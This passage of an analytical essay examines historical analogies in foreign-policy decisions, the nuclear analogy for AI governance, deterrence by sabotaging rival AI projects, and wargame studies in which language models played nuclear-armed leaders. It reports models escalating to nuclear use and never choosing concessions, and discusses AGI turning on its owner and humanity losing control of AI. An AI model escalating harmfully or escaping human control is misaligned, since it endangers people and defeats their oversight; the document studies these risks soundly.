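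George Ball, the second-ranking official at the State Department, argued from the French defeat at Dien Bien Phu. In June 1965 he reminded President Johnson that the French had lost with 250,000 experienced troops of their own and 205,000 South Vietnamese. McGeorge Bundy, Johnson's national security adviser, replied in a memo that France had been a colonial power, divided at home, and that the United States was neither. Johnson heard plenty of disagreement. *Lyndon Johnson and Robert McNamara on 2 July 1965* (University of Virginia Press) lists the rival papers his advisers wrote, including a "compromise solution" from Ball and a "middle way" from William Bundy, McGeorge's brother. *Meeting Between the President and His Advisors* (Dawes, 2021) reports that Ball warned on 21 July of a long and unwinnable war. North Vietnam won in 1975, after more than 58,000 Americans had died.

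### Whether analogies guide decisions or only justify them

Other scholars think leaders mostly choose a policy first, then look for a historical parallel to match. Mumford (2015), in *Parallels, prescience and the past*, argues that this became more common after the 11 September 2001 attacks, when supporters of invading Iraq compared Saddam Hussein to Hitler and opponents compared the war to Vietnam.

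On this view, Johnson fought in Vietnam for domestic political reasons. An analysis from Air University, the US Air Force's centre for military education, holds that fear of a "soft-on-communism" backlash drove the decision as much as anything else. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *No Good Choices* stresses his domestic programme instead. On 30 June the House had almost defeated a bill to help needy families with their rent, and his voting rights bill had not yet become law. In mid-July Johnson said he did not want "to be known as a War President", as Herring (2015) recounts in *The War Bells Have Rung*.

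The problem is that both explanations fit the choice Johnson made. Korea gave him a reason not to provoke China, and his domestic bills gave him a reason not to call up the reserves or ask Congress for a large sum of money.

Khong's best evidence is that officials used the analogies privately, in interviews and secret papers, as well as in speeches. Their choice of analogy also matched their experience. Dean Rusk, the secretary of state, had run East Asian policy during the Korean War, while Ball had worked as a lawyer for the French. Even Mumford's article contains an example of private use. President George W. Bush expected a long war, and at a meeting the day after the 2001 attacks he was frustrated that everyone was thinking of the short Gulf War of 1991.

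But people also argue for their preferred policies in private, and the timing in 1965 is a problem for Khong's argument. On 21 July Henry Cabot Lodge, who was about to return to Saigon as ambassador, asked his colleagues, "Can't we see the similarity to our own indolence at Munich?" The State Department's *Notes of Meeting* also record him opposing a diplomatic move because it would "harden the enemy". But four days earlier the deputy defence secretary had cabled that Johnson already intended to approve the troops, so Lodge's remark can hardly have produced that decision. Johnson later wrote, in *Johnson Recalls His Decision to Commit Troops (1965)*, that retreat would have opened the path to a third world war, but by then he had a failed policy to defend.

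Officials also kept comparing Vietnam with Korea after Ball had pointed out the differences. Khong attributes this to people's tendency to hold on to a familiar story and discount facts that don't fit it. But officials who only wanted a justification would have behaved the same way. The evidence probably supports a modest version of Khong's claim, in which analogies made some options look sensible and others reckless, while domestic politics influenced which of the sensible ones Johnson chose. A forecaster who knows which past crisis a leader has in mind can therefore infer something about what that leader will rule out.

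### Experiments on analogies

Experiments can separate the effect of an analogy from the other reasons for a policy. In 1981 the psychologist Thomas Gilovich gave students of international conflict an invented crisis in which a large dictatorship threatened a small democratic neighbour. Some read a version with details that recalled the Second World War, and others read one that recalled Vietnam. Refugees fled in railway boxcars in the first version and in small boats in the second, and officials met in Winston Churchill Hall or Dean Rusk Hall. These details had no bearing on what the United States should do, but the students who read the Second World War version recommended more forceful intervention. Students with nothing at stake may be easier to sway than a president, but the result shows that an irrelevant resemblance can affect people's judgement.

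A much larger study, *Historical Analogies and Public Support for Foreign Policy Action* (2026), tested whether presidents gain support by citing history. An earlier version, Blair, Lendway and Schwartz's *Learning From Yesterday, Today* (2024), describes its three surveys of 4,444 Americans in total. Each person read about a crisis in 2030 and the president's response. In one scenario, China invaded Taiwan and the president proposed a strong military response. Some respondents also read that he had justified it by citing Munich, while a control group read no justification. Other scenarios paired a Chinese base in Panama with the Cuban Missile Crisis, mass killing in Myanmar with the war in Bosnia, and Iran's nuclear programme with the wars in Vietnam and the Philippines.

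On average, an analogy raised the share of people who thought the president had chosen the best strategy by 7.4 percentage points. It raised the share who expected success by 7.8 points and the share who thought well of the president's abilities by 14.2 points. The Vietnam and Philippine analogies had no clear effect, probably because the president used them to argue against overthrowing Iran's government rather than for the limited strike he was proposing.

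Most of this effect may come from giving any reason at all. In the third survey, with 1,469 people, some read that the president was following his gut and others that he was following experts. In both cases, the conclusion about China was the same as the one drawn from the Munich analogy. The analogy was more persuasive than the gut feeling, but Blair and colleagues found no clear difference between the analogy and the experts. So a president who cites Munich may persuade people mainly by sounding well informed.

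In *When History Seems to Repeat Itself*, Ghilani, Luminet and Klein (2022) tested whether historical analogies change people's forecasts of a policy's results, as distinct from their support for it. In the first two experiments, 132 Belgian students and 392 British adults read that either harsh treatment of Germany at Versailles in 1919 or appeasement at Munich had led to the Second World War. They then read that the United States had been either tough or conciliatory in nuclear talks with Iran. If people forecast by analogy, those who read about Munich should have seen more danger in a conciliatory policy, and those who read about Versailles more danger in a tough one. This pattern did not appear overall in either experiment, though there were signs of it among people who followed current events less closely.

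Across all four experiments, the effect was only 0.08 standard deviations. If one person reads a historical lesson that makes the present policy look dangerous and another reads the opposite lesson, the first will be more pessimistic about 52% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Among less informed people, the figure is about 57%. Analogies seem to affect a president's popularity more than people's expectations, and to affect expectations least among people who know the present case well.

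### Listing likenesses and differences

The historian Ernest May concluded in *"Lessons" of the Past* (1973) that officials tend to seize on the first analogy that comes to mind and don't test it. He and the political scientist Richard Neustadt proposed a remedy in *Thinking in Time* (1986). They wanted staff to slow the rush to act by first listing what they knew about a situation, what was unclear and what they were presuming, as War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* explains. Staff would then write down how each past case resembled the present one and how it differed.

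Ball had done this for Korea in October 1964. The obvious likenesses were a communist North, a non-communist South and an American ally in danger. But in Korea the United States had a UN mandate, the South had a stable government, and the war began when a large army crossed the border. In Vietnam there was no mandate, governments in Saigon kept falling, and guerrillas fought what looked partly like a home-grown revolt. American Diplomacy's *From the Korean to the Vietnam Wars* (2011) focuses on the last difference, arguing that officials were right to see Korea as a war directed by the major communist powers, but that the war in Vietnam had local roots. This matters because an army can push an invader back across a border much more easily than it can end a revolt.

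A list like this doesn't show which items matter. Neustadt and May therefore warned that anyone who uses an analogy is making a claim about causes. The Strategist's *Another Munich crisis?* (2025) applies this point to the war in Ukraine. Anyone who compares a peace deal there with Munich is claiming that the similarities decide the outcome and that the differences, such as Russia's nuclear weapons, do not. The article suggests asking what new evidence would make the analogy implausible, and someone who can't answer is probably using it as a slogan.

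We can also check how things turned out for people who used the same analogy before. *Learning and foreign policy* (Levy, 1994) names five leaders who invoked Munich: Harry Truman in Korea, Anthony Eden at Suez, John F. Kennedy over Cuba, Johnson in Vietnam and George H. W. Bush in the Gulf. Bush won quickly. Kennedy got the Soviet missiles out of Cuba, though he secretly agreed to remove American ones from Turkey. Truman saved South Korea but fought to a stalemate, Eden had to withdraw from Egypt, and Johnson's war ended in defeat. Five cases are too few for a useful base rate, but they give no reason to think that standing firm usually works.

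### The nuclear analogy for AI

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. The works fall into four groups, which cover early control of a new technology, rivalry between states, international institutions, and domestic safety rules. Many proposals are modeled on a nuclear institution, most often the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites.

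Critics say that AI and nuclear weapons are too different for the comparison to be useful. Hatz agrees that they differ but thinks the comparison still helps in three ways. First, it supplies concepts, such as deterrence. Second, it shows what to avoid. For example, the philosopher Toby Ord notes that Soviet spies got into the wartime American bomb programme despite its extreme secrecy, and concludes that AI developers shouldn't put off safety work in the hope of a long, secret lead. Third, it makes radical ideas respectable, since American officials once seriously proposed international control of all dangerous nuclear work.

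Hatz chose works that set out to derive advice from nuclear history and left out those that discussed the analogy without recommending anything, so the sample favours people who already found the analogy useful. More importantly, only one of the three uses, forecasting, requires the nuclear and AI cases to be alike. A concept such as deterrence can help an analyst describe a situation even if it turns out not to apply there. But Ord's warning is a forecast that secrets will leak, and it holds only if whatever made secrets leak in the 1940s is also present in AI companies. It probably is, since these companies employ many people and rivals badly want their secrets.

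Horowitz and Kahn (2025), in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, raise three objections to the analogy:

- AI has uses throughout the economy, while the most important geopolitical use of nuclear technology is in weapons.
- Nobody can build a bomb without plutonium or enriched uranium, which a few states can control. AI's nearest equivalent is advanced chips, but smugglers move chips, rivals learn to make them, and better methods reduce the number needed.
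- A state either has a nuclear weapon or doesn't, and even an old one changes how others treat it. AI becomes more useful by degrees.

They would rather copy bodies that set standards for widely used technology, such as the International Civil Aviation Organization. Their second objection is the weakest. Moonshot expected its major releases to take twice as long without overseas chips, which suggests that suppliers can still slow a competitor down, even if they can't stop it. On the third, they concede that superintelligence might give its creator a lasting advantage, though they consider the idea ambiguous and unproven. People who expect such an advantage have proposed a different nuclear analogy, based on deterrence instead of inspections.

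### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

In "Superintelligence Strategy" (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the technology entrepreneur Alexandr Wang compare competition over superintelligence to nuclear deterrence. Under mutual assured destruction, neither superpower could launch a nuclear attack without losing its own cities. Under what they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, if a state tried to dominate the others with superintelligence, its rivals would sabotage the project. The rivals might begin with spying and covert tampering, go on to cyber attacks on data centres or power stations, and finally bomb them. Hendrycks and his colleagues think states are already vulnerable in this way, and that governments should make the situation more stable.

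Neustadt and May's method reveals some real similarities. In both cases, two great powers lead, each fears that the other could gain a decisive advantage, and neither can fully protect itself. The cases differ in how the threat works.

| | Nuclear deterrence | Deterrence by sabotage |
|---|---|---|
| What the threat is meant to prevent | An attack | A research project |
| How rivals find out | Radar and satellites detect missiles | Spies must judge progress inside a laboratory |
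| When the threat must be carried out | After the attack | Before the project succeeds |
| What the offender loses | Its cities | Data centres, and months or years of work |

The last two rows matter most. If superintelligence were worth 100 points to the state that built it first, and that state would lose 20 if sabotaged, trying would be the better choice unless the chance of successful sabotage were above 83%. If spies recognise the project in time 80% of the time, and sabotage works 80% of those times, the chance is only 64%, which is too low to deter the state. With nuclear weapons, an attacker that hoped to gain 100 points but would lose 1,000 in retaliation should hold back if the chance of retaliation is just over 9%. Nuclear deterrence can therefore work even when retaliation is very uncertain, whereas deterrence by sabotage requires a reliable saboteur.

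Detection is difficult because, although a large data centre is easy to see from space, what it is computing is not, and a breakthrough in method might need no new buildings. The proposal by Hendrycks and colleagues relies on espionage to fill these gaps, and companies with thousands of employees do leak. But if Chinese spies have penetrated American companies as thoroughly as some researchers believe, China may see more than the United States does, and the threat may not be mutual.

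States must also roughly agree on what would justify sabotage, which is a serious problem because, as Horowitz and Kahn point out, AI improves by degrees. The clearest line that Hendrycks and colleagues offer is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems rapidly improve their successors without human help. Even this would come gradually. People were still involved in most code changes at Google DeepMind in October 2026, and it is hard to say whether a rival should act when that share falls to 50%, 10% or 1%. Supporters can fairly answer that nuclear deterrence also worked with vague lines, but a vague line is less dangerous when everyone can see an army crossing it.

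The nuclear analogy supports two opposite conclusions about retaliation. In a work that Hatz reviews, Seth Baum and colleagues suggest that rival AI powers could coexist fairly peacefully if each threatened to retaliate for attacks on its essential AI infrastructure. If those threats work, they also deter the sabotage that Hendrycks and colleagues' argument relies on. The conclusion depends on whether a government fears its rival's superintelligence more than its rival's retaliation. James Fearon's argument that even a huge AI advantage wouldn't make it safe to invade a nuclear-armed state gives a government with nuclear weapons some reason to fear retaliation more.

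Escalation is the greatest danger, because an attack on a data centre in Texas or Inner Mongolia would be an attack on a nuclear power. Hendrycks and colleagues propose that states spell out in advance the steps they might take, so that a rival doesn't mistake a limited attack for the start of a war, and that they build data centres far from cities. These measures would help limit deaths, but they would also make an attack easier to order, which strengthens the threat and makes it more likely that someone will carry it out. Hendrycks and Adam Khoja later replied to critics in "AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option", which argues that the idea is better than the alternatives. Showing that it is risky therefore isn't enough to refute their argument, but the risk does count against treating the long nuclear peace as evidence that the idea would work.

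Attacks on nuclear programmes are a closer analogy than nuclear deterrence, because they too were meant to stop a rival from acquiring something. Israel bombed reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007, and Israel and the United States struck Iran's nuclear sites in 2025. None of the three countries had nuclear weapons. The United States did not attack the Soviet programme in the 1940s, and it considered attacking China's in the early 1960s but did not. This record suggests that great powers would be reluctant to bomb each other's data centres and more willing to try covert sabotage. It also suggests that an attack can delay a rival without ending its efforts, since Stuxnet only slowed Iran down and Iraq responded to the 1981 attack with a larger secret programme.

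### When an analogy can support a forecast

An analogy supports a forecast only if the feature the two cases share caused the outcome in the earlier case, and no difference between them would stop it from having the same effect in the later one. As Ghilani and colleagues describe it, people who reason by analogy claim that one situation led to a certain result, that the present situation is like it, and that the present one will therefore lead to a similar result. The claim about what led to the earlier result is often weaker than the claim that the two situations are alike, although people usually argue about the likeness.

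Hitler wanted to fight Czechoslovakia in 1938 and was annoyed that the Munich agreement deprived him of the chance, so war would probably have come whatever Britain and France did. The cause was that his aims had no limit they could accept, although the usual lesson drawn from Munich is that concessions caused the war. Someone who forecasts that China would attack other countries after taking Taiwan therefore needs evidence, which the events of 1938 can't provide, that Beijing's aims are similarly unlimited.

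Even a good analogy should change a forecast only moderately. Laplace's rule for estimating a probability from very few cases adds one to the number of times the event happened and two to the number of cases, then divides the first by the second. This gives 50% with no cases and 67% after one case in which the event happened. If there is only a 30% chance that the past case shares the relevant cause with the present one, the forecast should be 0.3 × 67% + 0.7 × 50%, or about 55%. Allison tries to get beyond this limit by collecting sixteen cases of rising powers, but each added case must share the cause too.

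Any forecast drawn from the Baruch Plan, the American proposal of 1946 for international control of atomic energy, depends on why the Soviet Union rejected it. One work in Hatz's review concludes that Moscow saw the plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance, and warns that rivals will reject AI agreements that lock in one country's lead. That explanation would support the forecast that China will refuse any deal that leaves it permanently second. But Joseph Stalin also wanted his own bomb and did not want foreign inspectors in a closed country. If those were the real causes, even a deal that let China catch up would fail, unless inspectors could verify compliance without seeing much else.

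## Whether AI breaks the assumptions of the theories

A new technology undermines a theory only if it removes a premise that the theory needs to reach its conclusion. Some people think AI is so unlike anything before it that neither past cases nor the theories built from them can tell us much, but novelty alone doesn't show this, because every important technology was new once.

Nuclear weapons were radically new in 1945, but there was still no government above the great powers, so realists still had reason to expect rivals to distrust each other. The weapons did remove the premise that one great power could win an all-out war against another with bearable losses, and theories that relied on that premise had to change. When a theory loses a premise, its conclusion may still be true, but the theory no longer gives a reason to believe it.

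Theories of international relations mostly assume that power changes gradually, that governments can observe capabilities, and that people make the decisions. If AI shifted power within a few years, power transition theory would be little help in predicting when a war might start. Bargaining theory doesn't assume slow change, and it implies that fast change is more dangerous.

### Capabilities that nobody can count

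When the United States and the Soviet Union first capped their long-range missiles in 1972, each could count the other's launchers by satellite, but satellites can't show what an AI model can do. Researchers testing unreleased models found weaknesses in cryptography, and outsiders know about them only because Anthropic and OpenAI announced them.

A hidden improvement in training methods could make satellite estimates badly wrong. Suppose the United States has 70% of the world's computing power for AI and China has 12%, a ratio of nearly six to one. If Chinese researchers secretly found a way to get three times as much from each chip, the effective ratio would fall below two to one, but estimates from American satellites would still put it at nearly six to one.

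Governments may not know how well their own AI systems would work in a war either. *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, contrasts AI with ships and warheads, which analysts can count and whose physics they understand. Even an accurate benchmark would not show how a model would perform in battle, and rival militaries may first use their systems against each other in a real war.

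Analysts can measure inputs instead. *The Future of Artificial Intelligence Governance and International Politics* (Henry and Shattuck), a report on an October 2025 conference, suggests computing operations per month, secured electricity, and verified access to critical minerals. *Strong Artificial Intelligence* (Zweibelson, 2026), an article from Marine Corps University Press, suggests that groups of specialists, large data centres and advanced chips might be enough to reveal an AGI project, even though it would emit no radiation. These signs would help inspectors check a limit on chips, but they would not reveal the secret method in the example above.

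Rivals have often misjudged each other's weapons. In the late 1950s, many Americans believed in a "missile gap" and expected the Soviet Union to have hundreds of intercontinental missiles within a few years. By September 1961, American officials had used satellite photographs to cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers. Realists expect such mistakes and use them to explain why arms races escalate, so realism can still apply when states have poor information about their rivals' AI. Bargaining theorists treat uncertainty about a rival's strength as a cause of war.

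Poor information may still make leaders behave differently. According to the AI Frontiers commentary, Germany stayed in the naval race with Britain despite launching 17 capital ships between 1908 and 1912 to Britain's 29, or 59% as many. China has deterred the United States with about 600 warheads to the American 3,700, or 16%. The commentary argues that leaders would not accept either ratio in AI, because they think that falling behind means losing everything. Leaders who can't tell which ratio is closer to their own position have even more reason to assume the worst.

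AI is more likely to break the assumptions of liberal institutionalism, which relies on states detecting cheating. In the toy calculation of cheating on an agreement, a state complied if it valued next year's points at least half as much as this year's. If a hidden training method let it cheat for five years before being caught, instead of one, it would comply only if it valued next year's points at least 87% as much. Institutionalists can still forecast agreements on things that inspectors can count, such as chips, but they have much less reason to expect a ban on dangerous research to last.

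### Decisions that people no longer make

According to *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that people will stay in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. The AI Frontiers commentary gives good reasons to believe them. Political leaders usually trust their own judgement, and few would hand over the most important decision of their lives. In China, only the chairman of the Central Military Commission, who also leads the Communist Party, can order a launch. A study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from China's army found none for nuclear decisions.

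These reasons apply better to the launch order than to the work that comes before it. A leader chooses between options that staff have prepared and relies on the staff's assessment of what the enemy is doing. Henry and Shattuck warn that an official overloaded with model outputs can end up approving them without scrutiny. Weapons that manoeuvre around radar could also cut the time for a decision from 15–30 minutes to under 10, according to AI Frontiers, leaving less time to question the first assessment.

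Whether AI involvement in state decisions matters to a theory depends on what the theory assumes about the people in charge. Waltz's realism assumes only that the state acts as one and wants to survive. An AI adviser that pursued only the state's survival would fit this assumption better than most presidents do. Constructivists assume much more about the people in charge. They explain the absence of nuclear attacks since 1945 partly by a taboo, which rests on a revulsion that a machine may not share.

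| School | If rivals can't see each other's AI capabilities | If AI makes or steers the decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Realism | Holds, with more fear and more mistakes | Holds if the AI tries to keep the state alive |
| Liberal institutionalism | Holds only for limits that inspectors can check | Holds if the AI values future gains from cooperation |
| Constructivism | Mostly holds, since beliefs about a rival matter more than counts | Fails unless the AI has absorbed the same norms |
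| Power transition theory | May hold, but nobody can tell when parity arrives | Holds if the AI cares about the state's rank |

### The case for a break with the past

Henry Kissinger, the former US secretary of state, spent his last years writing about AI. *Genesis* (2024), which he wrote with Eric Schmidt and the former Microsoft executive Craig Mundie, came out a year after his death. The Washington Times (2024) summarised it as a warning that humanity must prepare to no longer be in charge of Earth. According to Coleman's (2025) review, *Artificial Intelligence, Hope, and the Human Spirit*, the book presents AI as a force that could upend relations between states, companies and individuals. The book also warns that people who can't follow an AI's reasoning might return to a "premodern acceptance of unexplained authority" (quoted in Publishers Weekly, *Genesis*).

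Kissinger and his co-authors expect states to race to be first, because each fears what a rival would do with AI that can out-think it. They think the race could end with humanity losing control, or with one victor whose power nobody can check. The second outcome would remove realism's most basic premise, that no government stands above states, because the victor would in effect be one.

But states would get there by behaving as realists expect, racing because they can't trust each other. Someone forecasting the next ten years could therefore accept much of *Genesis* and still use realism until the race was over. *The Path to AI Arms Control*, which Kissinger wrote with Allison, also calls AI unprecedented but still draws lessons from nuclear history.

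Jon Lindsay, a cyberwar sceptic, finds *Genesis* full of contradictions. In *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology* (Lindsay, 2025), he points out that the AI it describes brings both order and instability, and that it leaves leaders unable to trust the intelligence they receive while machines kill with little uncertainty. In logic, contradictory premises imply any conclusion, and therefore any forecast.

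Lindsay is a little unfair here. AI could cause instability during a race and order afterwards, and the war in Ukraine already combines very accurate drones with a great deal of false information. But he is right that a forecaster can't use an account compatible with both order and chaos to decide which to expect.

Zweibelson is more specific about which premises would fail. Unlike nuclear weapons, which do only what people designed them to do, AGI could change its own purpose and turn on its owner. He also imagines "phantasmal war", in which AGI uses cyber attacks, fake media and financial chaos to attack a society's shared sense of what is real, and the losing side might never know it had been at war. In his scenario for 2030, 80% of Taiwan's people suddenly stop wanting to resist China, and nobody can explain why.

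If this were possible, deterrence would fail, because a state can't threaten to retaliate for an attack it doesn't notice. Zweibelson therefore identifies an important premise, but he gives little evidence that AI could make it false. Today's deepfakes and scams fool some people some of the time, which is far less than changing most of a country's minds overnight.

His advice also relies on the thinking he wants to replace. He expects a danger of a first strike just before a rival reaches AGI, which follows from ordinary bargaining theory. He wants export controls to slow China, and thinks a lead of one or two years would give democracies time to reduce the risks, while three to six months might not. This advice assumes that governments stay in charge, can tell how far ahead they are, and benefit from winning. If AGI may well turn on its owner, it is doubtful that the winner would benefit,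 which makes the advice to race doubtful too.

### The case for continuity

Alex Weisiger, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, asks in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) what AGI could do in a war if it arrived. He takes no position on whether it will. AGI might make better and faster decisions than people, but he thinks both advantages have limits.

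Better decisions help less against an unpredictable opponent. Even a perfect intelligence wins only a third of the time at rock, paper, scissors against someone who chooses at random. Germany's defeat of France in 1940 depended on a deception that could have left the attacking army surrounded. Weisiger argues that even if AGI had found the best plan available, it would still have been a gamble. On a modern battlefield, AGI might also find the least deadly route through a well-prepared defence, but thousands of people could still die taking it.

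In Ukraine, each side quickly finds ways to jam, catch in nets or shoot down whatever equipment is working for the other, so both have to keep replacing it. Even an AGI that planned attacks in seconds would have to wait for factories to build more drones. This limit would weaken if AI also ran the factories, a possibility Weisiger doesn't discuss.

His main argument is that no rational government would attack a nuclear-armed rival as long as hiding the weapons is easier than finding them, launching them is easier than stopping them, and one successful hit would be intolerable. Suppose AI gave an attacker a 99% chance of destroying each of China's 600 or so warheads. If each attempt were independent, the chance of destroying them all would be about 1 in 400. But a single flaw in the network that carries launch orders could disable many weapons at once. So nuclear deterrence is very robust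 against an AI that is good at finding missiles, but less robust against one that is good at breaking into command systems.

Weisiger admits that AGI would probably help most in cyber conflict, but he says no AI could reliably reach a computer that isn't connected to a network. Stuxnet reached such computers at Natanz, though, apparently on USB sticks that people carried in. His claim that AGI could not talk people into betraying their core interests is more convincing, because people would become suspicious of any message that suited the enemy.

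Weisiger concludes that wars to stop a rival from building AGI are unlikely if policymakers agree with him about its limits, but many don't seem to. The AI Frontiers commentary quotes a line from President Trump's National Security Strategy that AI "will decide the future". Leaders might still start a war that Weisiger thinks is pointless, even if he is right about the technology.

Henry and Shattuck report that experts at the October 2025 conference also expected continuity. The experts thought AGI would probably arrive gradually, and they recommended fitting it into existing frameworks instead of inventing entirely new theories. But Weisiger and Lindsay published their essays alongside this report, so the three opinions are not independent. Scholars who have spent their careers on the existing frameworks also have some reason to want to keep them.

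### Lindsay's near-zero forecast

Lindsay puts the chance of AGI appearing in 2027, 2030 or 2041 at "approximately zero". Sensors can observe, weapons can act, and AI can fill in missing data, but in his view the judgement that guides military decisions is still as human as it was in the Bronze Age. Judgement includes goals, values and a sense of what is worth dying for, and he argues that computers don't care about anything. He also notes that AI companies, defence contractors and military buyers profit from stories about AGI, as people once profited from exaggerating cyberwar.

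Since he published this in November 2025, AI has done much that is hard to reconcile with so low a number. It has solved one of the Millennium Prize problems, come close to matching professional forecasters, and taken over writing most of the code at Google DeepMind. In February 2026, Zweibelson put the record score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of several thousand very hard questions from many disciplines, at 44.4%. By November, Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 74.2% with tools, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

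None of this settles the matter, because Lindsay defines AGI as one system that exceeds human ability in every area. AI agents were still poor at inventing new training techniques in 2026. But Lindsay puts the chance of AGI by 2041 at approximately zero, and that leaves 15 more years for progress, which has repeatedly surprised sceptics. His definition also makes the forecast less relevant to war. An AI that designed weapons and broke into networks better than anyone could change the balance of power, even if it was bad at comforting children and so did not count as AGI.

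His argument about judgement is stronger, because it concerns what people will choose to delegate. A general can use a system that plans very well and still decide what the war is for. The profit motive he describes is a reason to check claims about AGI carefully, but it doesn't show that they are false.

### AI models in a simulated nuclear crisis

Researchers can also have AI models play leaders and see how they behave. Kenneth Payne of King's College London did this with GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026). In each game, the players led two invented nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each pair of models played six games and each model played one against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

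On every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intention and then secretly chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement. The models moved at the same time and had 30 options, from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on cities. Payne also added accidents, which sometimes made a nuclear-level action more extreme than the model had chosen.

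In 95% of the games, at least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon, meaning a smaller one aimed at a military target. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, and the other two times GPT-5.2 chose a slightly less extreme option that an accident escalated. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when losing. Deadlines also made a large difference. GPT-5.2 was cautious in its four open-ended games against the other models and lost them all. When it had a deadline, it was willing to use nuclear weapons and won six of eight games.

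Newspapers and the AI Frontiers commentary reported the first result as the models choosing nuclear weapons 95% of the time, which is a much stronger claim than Payne's finding. The games had about 31 choices each, counting both sides, so if each choice had an independent 9% chance of being a nuclear attack, about 95% of games would include at least one.

The rules also rewarded escalation. The side that took the more extreme action generally gained territory, and a large enough gain won the game. A person playing to win under these rules might use nuclear weapons too. Payne did not run the game with human players, so the results can't show whether the models are more aggressive than people.

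Jensen and colleagues instead asked eight models single multiple-choice questions about real countries. The models gave about 380,000 answers to 151 scenarios, 76 of which were about escalation. On the escalation scenarios, each model chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in between 8% and 23% of its answers. Most of these were threats, and no model chose actual use more than 1.9% of the time. When the researchers asked the same escalation question five times, all five answers agreed in only 43% of cases. Describing a model as a hawk or a dove on the basis of a few games is therefore risky.

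An older study, *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024), did include people. It gave 214 national security experts a fictional crisis near Taiwan and had three OpenAI models simulate teams facing the same crisis. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did, compared with 10 for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o. The models were sometimes more aggressive than the experts, but there was no clear pattern by the second move. Telling a model that its players were pacifists or "aggressive sociopaths" made no significant difference. These models are now far out of date, so the study is more useful as a design for testing new models than as evidence about how new models behave.

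The AI Frontiers commentary objects that this research studies a situation that won't occur, since no leader will let AI order a launch or blindly follow its advice. It recommends studying arms races, misjudgement and shrinking decision times instead. Payne agrees that nobody proposes to let language models make nuclear decisions. His results still matter if staff use these models to draw up options, because a model whose reasoning never includes concessions might leave them off the list, and the leader would then not get to consider them.

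### Why agreement with a theory proves little

Two of Payne's seven scenarios were about a power transition. Models playing rising states took risks and those playing declining states fought to keep their status, much as power transition theory implies. In all of these games, models reasoned that they should act before the balance shifted. Payne says the results validate the theory's core predictions.

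But Payne's instructions had already told one model that it led a rising power and the other that it led a declining hegemon. They also stated that backing down would bring challenges all over the world. One model's explanation for its boldness was that "the scenario explicitly states this opportunity may not come again". A real test would give the models only figures for each state's economy and forces, vary how close the two states were to parity, and measure whether war became more likely near parity.

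In reply to the general charge of priming, Payne says that the three models behaved very differently with the same instructions, and that each kept its own style whichever state it led. This shows that the instructions didn't determine everything, but they may still have influenced what the models had in common, including their reasoning about rise and decline.

Even with better instructions, a language model that talks about credibility or windows of opportunity may be repeating international relations theories, because its training text includes decades of writing by strategists and scholars in the field. Suppose a reader gives power transition theory a 50% chance of being right. If models trained on its literature would behave as it implies 95% of the time if it is right and 90% of the time if it is wrong, seeing them do so should raise the reader's confidence only to about 51%. Playing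 thousands more games would not help much, because the models' behavior in all of them would reflect the same literature.

The effect of language on models' recommendations is another reason for suspicion. According to Jensen and colleagues, *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) found that some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English. The military balance is the same in both languages, so the difference probably comes from what people have written in each.

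The simulations are better evidence about AI advisers than about past states. If officials consult models that have learned power transition theory, they will get advice that a declining power must act soon. The theory could then become more accurate because governments follow advice based on it. Constructivists could easily explain this as a case of ideas shaping what states fear.

### If AI has no precedent

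People who say that AI is unprecedented often make confident forecasts about it. Zweibelson declares existing war theory obsolete and calls 2027 to 2030 the most crucial period in human history. He quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who write that if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like current methods, everyone on Earth will die. Others are equally sure that the first country to build it will dominate the world. If no past case resembles AI, history can't support any of these forecasts, but it also can't support Lindsay's near-zero probability or the expectation that politics and war will go on as usual.

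Yudkowsky and Soares could reply that they reason from how engineers train AI and don't need a precedent. That is fair, but their conclusion then depends entirely on the argument, and long chains of reasoning about untested technology have often gone wrong. Douhet's certainty about bombers also rested on a plausible argument and very few cases.

Uncertainty about whether the theories' assumptions still hold doesn't make every outcome equally likely. Suppose a forecaster gives a 70% chance that they hold, and thinks that if they do, the chance of a war among most of the great powers in the next ten years is about 8%, the figure that war statistics suggested. If the assumptions fail, the forecaster can only say that the chance is somewhere between 2% and 40%. The overall forecast then lies between about 6% and 18%, which is a wide range but rules out both near-certain war and near-certain peace.

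Nuclear arsenals still exist, governments still want to survive, and power stations still take years to build, so forecasts that depend only on these facts keep most of their support. Forecasts that depend on knowing how capable a rival's AI is, or on how an AI adviser will behave in a crisis, deserve much less confidence. Someone can accept this uncertainty and still fear a catastrophe, because even a 5% chance of losing control of AI would be alarming.

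## Making strategy when the theories disagree

Governments have to choose AI policies while scholars still disagree about which theory fits and whether its assumptions hold. A government could follow one theory, combine several, or look for a policy that would work tolerably well whichever theory is right.

### Combining the schools

In 2010, the political scientists Rudra Sil and Peter Katzenstein made the best-known case for combining theories. They called their approach analytic eclecticism, which means using mechanisms from rival schools of theory to explain one problem. An eclectic scholar starts from a problem that officials face, sets aside the philosophical disputes between schools, and asks how causes that the schools study separately affect one another. The resulting explanation should apply to a limited range of similar cases. Sil and Katzenstein wanted the schools to continue,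 since research within them shows which causes are likely to matter.

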